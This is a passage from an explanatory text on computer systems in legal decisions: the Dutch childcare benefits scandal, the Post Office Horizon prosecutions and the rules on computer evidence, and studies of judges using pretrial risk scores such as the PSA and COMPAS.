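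The court's 2021 review offers several explanations and stresses that none is a justification. The judges had interpreted the rule early, when they had seen few cases, and felt bound by that interpretation. The review compares this to swimming into a fish trap of the court's own making. The judges discussed the rule at length in 2014 and 2016, but some judges and legal staff recalled that colleagues strongly emphasized consistency and that it was hard to voice discontent with results in individual cases. The judges also gave weight to the benefits office's argument that parents would have no incentive to pay their own share if they risked losing only that amount.

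The judges also believed what the office told them about the consequences. When they asked at hearings how parents would cope, the office's representatives answered that parents could pay in 24 monthly instalments based on what they could afford. They said the office would not collect the remainder after that, unless the parents had acted with intent or gross negligence. In practice, the office ignored some of the parents' other debts when it worked out what they could afford. Disputes about debt collection went to the civil courts, so the administrative judges seldom saw what happened next. British judges similarly trusted the Post Office's computer evidence.

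The judges increasingly encouraged a settlement where a result was plainly too harsh. They did so in about 100 cases from 2015, which helped the families concerned. But the court kept no record of these settlements and did not tell the district courts about them. The review concludes that the settlements probably delayed a change to the rule itself. Similarly, in Robodebt, correcting individual debts left the averaging in place. The Raad van State did narrow the rule slightly. In 2016 it barred the office from going back more than five years and told it to ignore rounding differences. In March 2017 it ruled that the office had acted carelessly when it stopped the Dadim families' payments.

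### Whether the text required it

On 23 October 2019 the court abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in two judgments. Parliament had still not added a hardship clause, but the judges reinterpreted the existing provisions to leave room for the principle of proportionality in general administrative law. The court applied that principle in one judgment to deciding how much benefit a parent was entitled to, and in the other to reclaiming overpayments.

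The same court's change of reading is good evidence that the text had not compelled the earlier one, though not conclusive, since courts sometimes stretch a statute to escape an unjust result. According to the Raad van State, most legal scholars who have since commented think the old reading was wrong, while a minority defend it. The strict reading has more support for article 26 of the Awir, which concerns repayment. But even if that article obliges parents to repay every euro of an overpayment, the size of the overpayment depends on the entitlement. If Elif is entitled to €8,550, repaying the excess in full means repaying €450. The harsher consequence came from setting her entitlement at zero, and the strict reading has weaker support on that point.

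In December 2020 a parliamentary committee had gone further, saying that the judges should have set the statute aside on the basis of general principles of good administration. Bart Jan van Ettekoven, president of the judicial division, replied in a law journal that it was most unusual for a parliamentary committee to pass legal judgment on the highest administrative court (Van Ettekoven 2021). He had a point about the remedy. The Dutch constitution forbids judges to review whether acts of parliament are constitutional, and under the prevailing doctrine they can't apply proportionality where an act leaves no room for it. But the committee also made a milder criticism, which Besselink takes up, that judges had helped sustain a practice the law did not require. If that is correct, nobody needed to set the statute aside, and the 2019 judgments are an example of how to avoid doing so.

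By November 2021 the court largely agreed with its critics. An internal working group, in Raad van State's *Rapport werkgroep rechterlijke oordeelsvorming*, called its long adherence to the rule regrettable in hindsight. The main review concluded that the court could and should have changed course earlier, and apologised to the parents. It also worked out whom an earlier change would have helped. The table applies its method to three sums, the last two of which come from one of the 2019 judgments:

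| Case | Benefit received | Not accounted for | All-or-nothing repayment | Proportionate repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling of August 2011 | €60,000 | €58,400 | €60,000 | about €58,400 |
| Benefit for 2015 | €15,937 | €8,016 | €15,937 | about €8,016 |
| Benefit for 2014 | €15,937 | €2,174 | €15,937 | about €2,174 |

Parents with no proof at all would have owed the same under either reading, but those who, like Elif, had failed to prove only some of their own contribution would have owed far more under one than the other.

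### Inquiries, resignation and compensation

The committee's report was titled *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). In an article the following month, Alex Brenninkmeijer (2021), a former National Ombudsman, explained what the committee meant by "unprecedented": senior officials and politicians took a very long time to recognise what had gone wrong, the tax authority passed on extremely little information, and the treatment of parents bore no relation to what officials accused them of, often wrongly. The committee blamed lawmakers, the administration and the courts.

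The government resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election, and stayed on as a caretaker. Public prosecutors had decided that month not to criminally investigate the tax authority. In February 2024, a second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy more broadly, published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"). It again found that parliament, government and the courts had failed.

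Lawmakers added a proportionality requirement and a hardship clause to the Awir only after the 2019 judgments. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent harmed by either the all-or-nothing reading or excessive pursuit of fraud. By June 2021 about 42,000 parents had applied as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least that amount. Officials still had to decide which applicants qualified. Amnesty objected that a fixed sum did not provide redress for discrimination. Five years later the work was far from over, and the government still had a state secretary solely responsible for redress for these families.

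### What the model added

The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* uses the usual description of the affair as an algorithm scandal. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) also emphasizes algorithms. The longer Amnesty report is more careful, calling the model "a small but important" part of the affair and not attributing all the harm to discrimination.

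Even without the model, an official at the benefits office could have picked out Elif by searching a database for people with her nationality, or because of the childminding agency she used, which is how the Dadim families came under suspicion. A clerk applying the all-or-nothing reading to a paper file would then have reached the same €9,000. The courts had accepted that reading two years before the model existed, and 337 childcare benefit cases reached the Raad van State in 2011 and 2012 alone.

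If the office had kept the model but reclaimed money in proportion, Elif would still have been more likely than her Dutch neighbour to have her payments stopped and to face an official who suspected her without knowing why. She would probably still have struggled to find out which documents were missing, since the office refused to explain its decisions. But if she could not produce them, she would have had to repay only €450.

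The model made the selection of parents unequal and harder to challenge, which was a serious wrong even to those who repaid nothing. It may also have reinforced the harsh rule. The developers trained it on applications that officials had classified as incorrect, and if those included files with a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, the model would have learned to select more parents who made such mistakes. The model was kept secret, so parents could hardly challenge it in court. The Raad van State's review notes that no parent complained on appeal about risk profiles or the use of nationality.

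The two problems need different remedies. Amnesty wants a ban on using nationality in risk scores for crime and fraud. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*. Either measure would have made an official less likely to open Elif's file because of her nationality, but would not have reduced her debt once the file was open. Reducing the debt required a court willing to reinterpret the statute.

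## The Post Office Horizon prosecutions, where courts trusted the computer

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted about 1,000 people for shortfalls in post office accounts, relying heavily on a computer system called Horizon. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* takes that figure from the public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge. In many cases no money was missing. Nobody objected to the law, which makes it a crime to steal from a till or falsify accounts, whereas Dutch judges applied a harsh rule to missing payments that often really were missing.

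Most British post offices are small shops run by sub-postmasters, who work under contract for the state-owned Post Office. ICL, which later became part of Fujitsu, developed Horizon for these branches. In England and Wales, anyone can bring a private prosecution, and the Post Office did so in about 700 cases. In these cases it was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor.

### How Horizon arrived at a shortfall

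Horizon began replacing paper accounts in 1999. The person at the counter entered each transaction, such as a stamp sale, pension payment or deposit, on a terminal. The software used these entries to calculate how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each week, and later each month, the sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock and typed in the total. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall. Horizon could not detect whether any money was actually missing, so an error in its calculation looked the same as theft.

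The older standard contract made sub-postmasters liable for losses caused by their own "negligence, carelessness or error", and for any losses their assistants caused. It did not make them liable for losses caused by software faults. But in practice, the Post Office treated every shortfall as a debt unless the sub-postmaster could explain it. From 2005, the screen at the end of each accounting period let sub-postmasters pay the difference or accept it as money owed, but it had no option to dispute it, so they had to ring a helpline to do that.

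Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of about £2,000, which doubled as she followed the instructions. Sub-postmasters who could not pay a shortfall had to sign off the accounts to keep trading. Anyone who signed for cash that was not there committed false accounting, even if a Horizon error had caused the shortfall. Hamilton pleaded guilty to false accounting in 2007 after the Post Office agreed to drop a charge of theft, for which its own investigator had found no evidence.

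### The Callendar Square fault

One fault is named after a branch in Callendar Square, Falkirk, where it caused trouble in 2005. Each terminal in a branch kept its own copy of the accounts and sent new entries to the others. Sometimes the software on one terminal failed to release a lock, which stops two processes from changing the same data at once. The terminal then stopped receiving entries but otherwise seemed to work.

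Take a hypothetical sub-postmistress, Ruth, whose branch has two tills, one holding £10,000 and the other £5,000. The sums are invented, but the fault worked like this:

1. Ruth moves £3,000 in banknotes from the first till to the second and records the transfer out. Both terminals receive the entry.
2. The second terminal locks.
3. On the first terminal, Ruth records that the second till has received the money. This entry never reaches the second terminal.
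4. Her assistant, working at the second terminal, sees a transfer that still seems to be waiting and accepts it again.
5. When the lock clears, Horizon combines the entries and counts both receipts.

```
                        first till   second till    total
before the transfer         10,000         5,000   15,000
received once                7,000         8,000   15,000
received twice               7,000        11,000   18,000
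cash in the tills            7,000         8,000   15,000
apparent shortfall                                  3,000
```

Ruth counts £15,000 and owes the Post Office £3,000. All the entries carry valid user names, so an investigator concludes that the branch was careless or dishonest. The failed lock left a warning in a technical event log, but Fujitsu holds that log and Ruth does not know it exists.

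In January 2006, a Post Office manager wrote that the Callendar Square branch had reported another loss, of around £43,000, which had since corrected itself. Support staff had told the sub-postmaster they could find no problem. The following month, a Fujitsu support engineer, Anne Chambers, noted that the fault had been around for years and affected several branches most weeks. Fujitsu released a fix that spring. According to evidence in later litigation, the fault affected about 30 branches.

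### From proving the computer worked to presuming it

Until 2000, the Post Office would have had to show that Horizon was working before it could use a printout in court. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred computer-produced documents as evidence unless two conditions held. There had to be no reasonable grounds to think improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate, and the computer had to have been working properly, or any malfunction had to be of a kind that did not affect the document. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out this test and what replaced it.

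The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. The old test could produce odd disputes. In a drink-driving case that year, the clock on a breath-testing machine was more than an hour wrong. A lower court held that this prevented prosecutors from relying on the alcohol reading, but the House of Lords ruled that the clock had no bearing on the reading.

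Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000. Since then courts have presumed, under common law, that a computer was working correctly. This presumption is rebuttable. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on the software must prove that it was working correctly.

Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports that the Post Office argued for the repeal when the Law Commission consulted, and suggests that it wanted to make private prosecutions easier. That may have been the motive, but the Post Office cannot have been trying to hide known faults in Horizon, because the consultation came before the system reached the branches. The article also reports the barrister Paul Marshall's criticism that the Law Commission wrongly assumed most computer errors are visible to the operator and result from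 what the operator typed. The Callendar Square fault does not fit either assumption, because Ruth could not see it and the entry it left only looked like an operator's mistake.

To rebut the presumption, she would have needed Fujitsu's event logs and its list of known errors. But to persuade a judge to order their disclosure, she would have had to explain what she expected to find. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that the burden often falls on the party who knows least about the technology. Robodebt recipients had a similar problem with old payslips, but some could get copies from a former employer.

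It is harder to establish how many convictions the presumption caused. Many defendants pleaded guilty, so no court tested the data in their cases. According to Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025), the ministry also cautions that changing the evidence rules would not have dealt with the deliberate failure to disclose evidence. After section 69 was repealed, Fujitsu employees kept signing statements that closely followed its wording, including an assurance that the system had been operating properly. If the section had still applied, the Post Office might have produced the same assurance, but it would at least have needed a witness whom defence lawyers could ask how he knew. The presumption probably did most damage before trial, when investigators treated a shortfall as proof of a loss and lawyers advised clients who could not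 explain the shortfall to plead guilty.

### What Fujitsu's engineers knew

Fujitsu's support staff kept a "known error log", which described faults and how to deal with them, and a separate record of each incident. They could also access a branch's accounts remotely. In the first version of Horizon, they could insert transactions that appeared to have come from the branch's own counter, and the sub-postmaster might never find out. They needed some access of this kind to repair damaged accounts, but it meant that an entry under Ruth's name did not prove that she or her assistant had made it. For years the Post Office publicly denied that anyone could alter branch accounts remotely.

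The Callendar Square fault came up in court in October 2010, when the Post Office prosecuted Seema Misra, a sub-postmistress in Surrey, for stealing about £74,000. She had admitted false accounting but denied theft, and her lawyers argued that Horizon might have caused the shortfall. They repeatedly failed to get the data their expert wanted. Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, told the jury that the Callendar Square fault would have left traces in the logs and that he had found none in the logs from her branch.

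Even if Jenkins was right about that fault, it was only one possible cause. Shortly before the trial, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed a different bug, which had created hidden discrepancies at about 60 branches. They warned in their notes that news of the bug might affect court cases in which sub-postmasters disputed Horizon's accuracy. The jury heard nothing of this and convicted Misra. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

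In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, wrote that Jenkins had breached his duty to the court as an expert witness by not disclosing bugs he knew about. He advised the Post Office to stop using Jenkins as a witness. The convicted sub-postmasters did not learn of this advice until 2020. Jenkins told the public inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert's duties to him. If so, the lawyers who called him share the fault, because they were supposed to know those duties and to ask what else was in the records.

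### The Bates and Hamilton judgments

Before 2019, judges repeatedly accepted Horizon's figures. In 2005 the Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, for about £26,000. He could not afford a lawyer. In January 2007 the judge concluded that Horizon must have been working properly and ordered him to pay the debt and the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

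Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster from Wales, organised a joint lawsuit by 555 claimants. This attracted outside funding, which paid for a computer expert. The Post Office at first resisted handing over the known error log. Once the expert had it, he could match engineers' descriptions of a fault with what had happened in individual branches. Neither Castleton nor the expert in Misra's case had been able to do this.

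The High Court judge Peter Fraser decided *Bates v Post Office* in stages. In March 2019 he ruled on the contracts, finding that under the older standard contract the Post Office had to prove that a shortfall resulted from the sub-postmaster's fault or an assistant's actions before it could demand the money. In December, in the Horizon Issues judgment, he found that the version of the software in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust", that its replacement was only slightly better in its early years, and that bugs had created false shortfalls under both. He compared the Post Office's defence of the system to insisting that the earth is flat. Fraser also sent a file to the Director of Public Prosecutions because he doubted the truth of evidence that Fujitsu employees had given in other courts.

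The claimants had settled days earlier for £58 million, and City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that most of it went on legal fees. The presumption could be rebutted, but doing so had taken hundreds of people and tens of millions of pounds.

Fraser's civil court could not overturn criminal convictions. The Criminal Cases Review Commission referred dozens of suspected miscarriages of justice to the Court of Appeal. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (April 2021), the court quashed the convictions of 39 people and upheld three in which Horizon's reliability had not been essential to the prosecution. The judges ruled that the 39 could not have had fair trials because the Post Office had withheld what it knew about Horizon. As a separate ground, they ruled that the Post Office's failures were so serious that prosecuting the 39 at all was an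 affront to the conscience of the court. They said the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown by Horizon as a certain loss and leaving the accused to disprove it.

### Quashing convictions by statute

*Hamilton* cleared only people who had appealed. Many others had died or wanted nothing more to do with courts. By January 2024 judges had overturned about 100 convictions, and a television drama, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, had made the delay a national issue. In May that year Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed convictions by category without a hearing. It covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, while Scotland passed its own Act. The UK Act quashes a conviction only if the person worked in a post office that used Horizon, the offence was one such as theft, fraud or false accounting, and the prosecutor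 was the Post Office or a public prosecution authority that the Act covers.

Critics objected that Parliament was doing a court's work, and that if a majority of MPs could declare people innocent, a later majority might interfere in cases with less merit. The Lady Chief Justice, Sue Carr, told MPs that it was wrong to suggest the courts could not cope with the appeals. Quashing convictions by Act, without examining the evidence in each case, would also clear some guilty people. The Post Office had told the justice secretary that it expected to oppose more than 300 appeals if they came to court. Its record made that poor evidence of guilt, but no one could claim that every conviction was wrong.

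Ministers accepted that the Act would benefit some guilty people, but anyone seeking compensation had to sign a statement of innocence. Ministers argued that case-by-case appeals would take too long and that the circumstances were exceptional. They also said that the courts had not failed and that the Act set no precedent. The argument about time was strong because some of those convicted were elderly, but the assurance about precedent is weaker because no Parliament can bind a later one.

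As a concession to the judges, the Act excluded cases that the Court of Appeal had already considered and rejected. A sub-postmaster who had appealed and lost therefore stayed convicted, while one with similar evidence who had never appealed was cleared. The Act also excluded prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that there were about 100 of these and that the department was still delaying its review of them in July 2026.

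The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that 611 convictions have been quashed under the Act. Officials still have to identify whom the Act covers, and 174 people had not answered letters asking about their convictions. A lawyer for claimants said that many were too frightened and distrustful to deal with them.

### The inquiry, redress and the police

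Williams published the first volume of his final report in July 2025, after 226 days of hearings. It covers compensation and the harm to sub-postmasters, and leaves most questions of blame to a later volume. He found a real possibility that Horizon had contributed to 13 suicides. About 236 people had gone to prison. Many more lost savings or a business without facing charges, and about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation.

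He also found that Fujitsu employees knew the system had bugs. The Independent reports that senior people at the Post Office were aware Horizon could make errors, whereas City AM reports that officials "should have known". The difference matters to the police, who are investigating possible perjury and perverting the course of justice, because carelessness is not enough for either offence.

By 31 January 2026, victims had received about £1.44 billion across three schemes, but 2,434 people had not received full redress. Claimants can choose a fixed sum (£75,000, or £600,000 for those wrongly convicted) or have their losses assessed individually. The Justice Gap reports that fixed-sum offers took an average of 143 days against a target of 30, and assessed claims took 450. Williams criticised the Post Office and its advisers for being unnecessarily adversarial in settling claims. Hyde (2026),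 in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, blames the Post Office's own approach more than its lawyers.

Fujitsu has admitted a moral obligation to contribute to a bill expected to reach £2 billion but has paid nothing, so taxpayers have paid instead. For two decades the sub-postmasters were in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. They lost savings, and some went to prison, because they were held responsible for software they could not inspect.

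Nobody has yet stood trial over the false prosecutions. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution by May 2026. The police aim to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but warned that this could take up to five years longer unless the team grew from 111 investigators to 210. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* (2026) reports that the Post Office's former general counsel, who had led its side of the *Bates* litigation, was facing disciplinary proceedings in June.

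### What should replace the presumption

The Ministry of Justice took evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. It proposed reform for evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not for evidence that a device merely captures or records. The presumption would still apply to text messages, photographs, breathalyser readouts and reports of what police extracted from a phone.

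There is a good argument for this narrower presumption. Courts handle a great many driving offences, and almost every fraud or rape case now includes digital material. If prosecutors had to prove that each phone and camera worked, trials would take longer and cost more, even though usually nobody doubts that the devices worked. EMM Legal's *‘Hard Cases Make Bad Laws’* says the consultation could lead to one of the biggest changes to prosecutors' obligations in a generation.

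But whether software generates evidence or only captures it is a poor guide to reliability. A breathalyser's readout is generated too, since its software calculates an alcohol level from a sensor's signal. Courts have better reasons to trust it because the government approves each model and the machine checks itself against a known standard when a suspect gives a sample. Horizon's output reached court without any comparable check. Courts could presume a computer reliable only if it had passed that kind of independent testing, and a defendant could still challenge the presumption with evidence about the particular machine.

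In February 2026 Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the House of Lords, proposed bringing back section 69. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew the amendment after the debate. The old section would be too crude now. The ministry thinks it could extend to every text message and email, and a routine statement from the supplier might satisfy it, as the Fujitsu statements suggest.

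Her second version, in March, would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Uncontested phone records would then have needed no argument. The version would also have required procedure rules to guarantee a fair chance to challenge the evidence. Its effect would have depended on those rules, because without the error logs Ruth could not have challenged the evidence and it would have been admitted unopposed.

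Marshall and several computer scientists had earlier proposed a remedy for that problem. The party relying on a system would first disclose its known faults, its error records and how its owners managed changes to it. That party would have to prove the system was reliable only if those records, or the defendant's evidence, gave reason for doubt. The scheme would add little work for routine devices with a clean record. If the Post Office had followed it in 2010, Misra's expert would have received the list of known errors before the trial. A prosecutor could still hide the list, but an explicit duty to produce one would make hiding it harder to excuse as an oversight.

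Courts need to know how often software that learns from data makes mistakes. PROBabLE Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that both section 69 and the presumption that replaced it are out of date, because police now use systems whose outputs are probabilities. A face-matching program may be "operating properly" when it picks out the wrong man, since its designers expect it to do so in some proportion of searches. Neither rule requires anyone to tell the court what that proportion is.

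Chakrabarti withdrew the March amendment as well. The Conservative peer James Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, thought the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules. Parallel Parliament records him reading from her letter about other countries. France requires a party to show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India requires authentication under a statute. Arbuthnot remarked that courts in those countries had kept working. New rules could introduce a duty of disclosure faster than an Act, but their effect would depend on their wording. In September 2026, the ministry's website still listed the call for evidence as closed and promised a summary of the responses "in due course".

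## Judges as users of risk scores and machine-written drafts

In the Horizon cases, judges had to decide whether to believe computer evidence. Judges also use software when making their own decisions. Many American judges see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant, and some judges' staff have used chatbots to research and draft orders. Unlike the clerk in the invented town or Australia's aged-care assessors, judges have full authority to reject what the software produces, so their decisions show how people use that authority when they have it.

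### From a criminal record to a score

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. A released defendant may miss a court date or commit a crime, while a jailed one may lose a job or a home over an unproven charge.

A pretrial risk score estimates the chance of misconduct from facts in the defendant's record. Developers study past defendants whom courts released, look for facts that went with misconduct, and give each fact a number of points. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American courts use, has a public formula. Suppose the police arrest Owen, a hypothetical 24-year-old, for a theft committed while he was awaiting trial on another charge. He has one earlier conviction, and he missed a court date last year. The PSA rates his risk of failing to appear like this:

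```
another charge pending at the time of the offence     1
an earlier conviction                                 1
one missed court date in the past two years           2
missed court dates more than two years ago            0
total                                                 4 out of 7
score on the six-level scale                          4
```

Separate calculations give him a score for new crime, also on six levels, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. The formula uses age but not race, gender or any other demographic information. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a second formula combines the three results with local considerations, such as how much misconduct the county will tolerate. This second formula recommends either cash bail or a "signature bond", which means release without a deposit. The county's tolerance is a policy choice, so a cautious county could recommend bail for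 Owen where a lenient one would not.

A score of 4 describes people with records like Owen's. If he missed his court date because he was in hospital, he gets the same two points as someone who ran away. The judge can ask him why he missed the date and disregard the recommendation.

### Loomis and the written warnings

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered Loomis's objection to a judge's use of a risk score at sentencing. Prosecutors had accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and taking a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a risk tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks on a scale of one to ten, and it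 rated Loomis high on all three.

The report warned that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison, but the prosecutor urged the judge to use them in sentencing. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

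Loomis argued that this had violated his right to due process in three ways. Northpointe kept its method secret, so he could not check whether the score was accurate. The score compared him with a group, although he had a right to an individualized sentence. And COMPAS took his gender into account. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge did not even know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

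The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments but restricted how judges may use the scores. A score may not be the deciding factor, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) says that any presentence report containing a COMPAS assessment must also list the assessment's limitations in writing. These include the secrecy of the method and, according to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, concerns about how risk factors correlate with race and the lack of testing on Wisconsin's population.

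The warnings do little to address Loomis's first objection. He wanted to find out how Northpointe had turned his record into a high score, and a judge who reads the new notice learns that nobody in the courtroom can find out. The judge knows the score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction, and so cannot tell how far to discount it. The court replied that Loomis could at least check the facts that went into the tool. But checking those facts would not have shown him how the tool used them, just as Dana could have checked her yearly earnings under Robodebt without discovering the averaging.

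Loomis's own case also suggests that judges may not heed warnings. The report carried a warning not to use the scores to decide on prison, but the judge cited them in ruling out probation. He later explained that he had used them only to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them. The Wisconsin Department of Justice defended this position when Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. Its *Brief in Opposition* (2017) describes a court that "considers—but does not base the sentence upon" the assessment. An appeal court can hardly test that distinction, since only the judge knows whether a high score made him more confident about prison. The judge needed the score only if it could affect the sentence, in which case Loomis had good reason to want to inspect it.

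The court's approach has some merit. Defendants cannot inspect a judge's hunches either, and a judge who must give independent reasons leaves a record that an appeal court can read. In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the majority but wrote separately that a judge who considers such a tool must record a meaningful process of reasoning. That record protects defendants better than a printed list of cautions. Publishing the formula, as the PSA's developers do, would have met the secrecy objection directly, but it would not have made a tool designed for managing offenders suitable for sentencing. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

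### What happens to the people a judge detains

*Loomis* settled whether judges may look at a risk score. Researchers have since asked whether judges decide better when they do, which is hard to measure because some outcomes are never observed. If a judge releases Owen and he commits a crime, the mistake is recorded, but if the judge detains him, nobody learns whether he would have come to court and stayed out of trouble. Comparing judges only on the people they release therefore ignores unnecessary detentions. It also distorts any test of the formula, because the formula would have released some people the judge detained.

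In a randomised trial in Dane County, researchers calculated a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), for every case and randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see it. The same judge therefore decided some cases with the score and some without. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the trial's first report, describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial.

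They count two kinds of mistake: a signature bond for someone who then misbehaves, and cash bail for someone who would have behaved without it. The second kind is invisible. But because chance decided which cases came with a score, both groups should contain the same proportion of people who would behave if released. Take invented results for two groups of 1,000 cases, and let N be the unknown number in each group who would behave:

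```

without score   with score
signature bond, then behaved                 600            610
signature bond, then misbehaved              150            130
cash bail, would have behaved              N - 600        N - 610
```

Whatever N is, the score has prevented 10 unnecessary bail decisions and 20 cases of misconduct, so the judge makes 30 fewer mistakes. The researchers can therefore measure the change in mistakes without knowing how many the judge made in either group.

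In the real data, the change was too small to distinguish from zero. This held for all three outcomes the researchers tracked: missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. The score did affect some decisions, since the judge agreed with the recommendation somewhat more often after seeing it:

| | Judge without score | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge and formula agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
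| Judge chose signature bond, formula recommended bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge required bail, formula recommended signature bond | 89 | 70 |

The judge required cash bail in about a quarter of cases in both groups, while the formula recommended it in more than a third. The score changed who had to post bail more than how many people had to, and the judge's selection was no more accurate with the score than without it.

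The formula never decided alone in the trial, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still estimate how well it would have done. Where judge and formula agree, they make the same mistakes, so only the disagreements affect the comparison. In cases where the judge saw no score, the outcome is known for the 195 people the judge released against the formula's recommendation, but unknown for the 89 who faced bail although the formula recommended release. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results the formula could have achieved.

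Even allowing for this uncertainty, the formula alone would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge, especially on non-white defendants, and would not have been significantly better at preventing misconduct. Which system is preferable depends on how bad each mistake is. For missed court dates, the evidence favours the judge if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, it favours the judge even if unnecessary bail is only about a third as bad as the crime. The evidence did not favour the formula at any weighting between 0.01 and 100, though at some weightings it was unclear which system was better.

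These results come from one county and about 40 per cent of the cases enrolled in the trial, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final findings. They also define mistakes narrowly. If Owen would have committed a crime on a signature bond, they count cash bail as correct, even if he pays it and commits the crime anyway.

### Judges who depart from the recommendation

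Much of the argument for keeping a judge in charge is that she may know something the formula leaves out. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this using 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's own risk tool added up points much as the PSA does and recommended detaining anyone at the highest level of risk for new crime. Judges overrode 18 per cent of recommendations, releasing 54 per cent of the people the tool recommended detaining and detaining 12 per cent of those it recommended releasing.

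A lenient judge may override the tool only because she accepts more risk, so the study compares her with the tool at her own release rate. If she releases 80 of every 100 defendants, the benchmark is the misconduct rate that would result from releasing the 80 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the tool does will match the benchmark, however many she releases. To beat it, a judge has to predict misconduct better than the tool does.

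To calculate the benchmark, the researchers needed to know how detained people would have behaved. The city's rota assigned defendants to judges almost at random within each shift, which let the researchers compare judges without a randomised trial. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk level, so their results give a good idea of how that whole group behaves. For each risk level, the researchers plotted the judges' release rates against the misconduct rates of those released, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent.

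This method requires more assumptions than the Dane County trial. If researchers assume nothing about the detained people and ignore how the rota assigned cases, the share of judges who do worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. Extending the line gives an estimate of 90 per cent. A more cautious version, which extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumes the result most favourable to the judges for everyone else, still gives at least 87 per cent.

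Overall, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points at the release rates they had chosen. An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though that estimate has a wide margin of error. Ten per cent of judges beat the tool, and the more accurate judges also tended to produce smaller racial disparities.

Angelova and colleagues found that the better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, gender, race, political party, a law degree and previous work as a prosecutor did not predict performance, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. The difference seemed to come from how judges used information that was not among the tool's inputs. In a survey, the better judges gave more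 weight to mental health, substance abuse and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also tended to detain more low-risk people after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

The setting limits what the study shows about human judgment. These judges usually made up their minds after quickly reading a written report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. They seldom asked the defendant anything, so Owen would have had little chance to mention the hospital. A judge with time to question the defendant might do better.

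### Why the two studies seem to disagree

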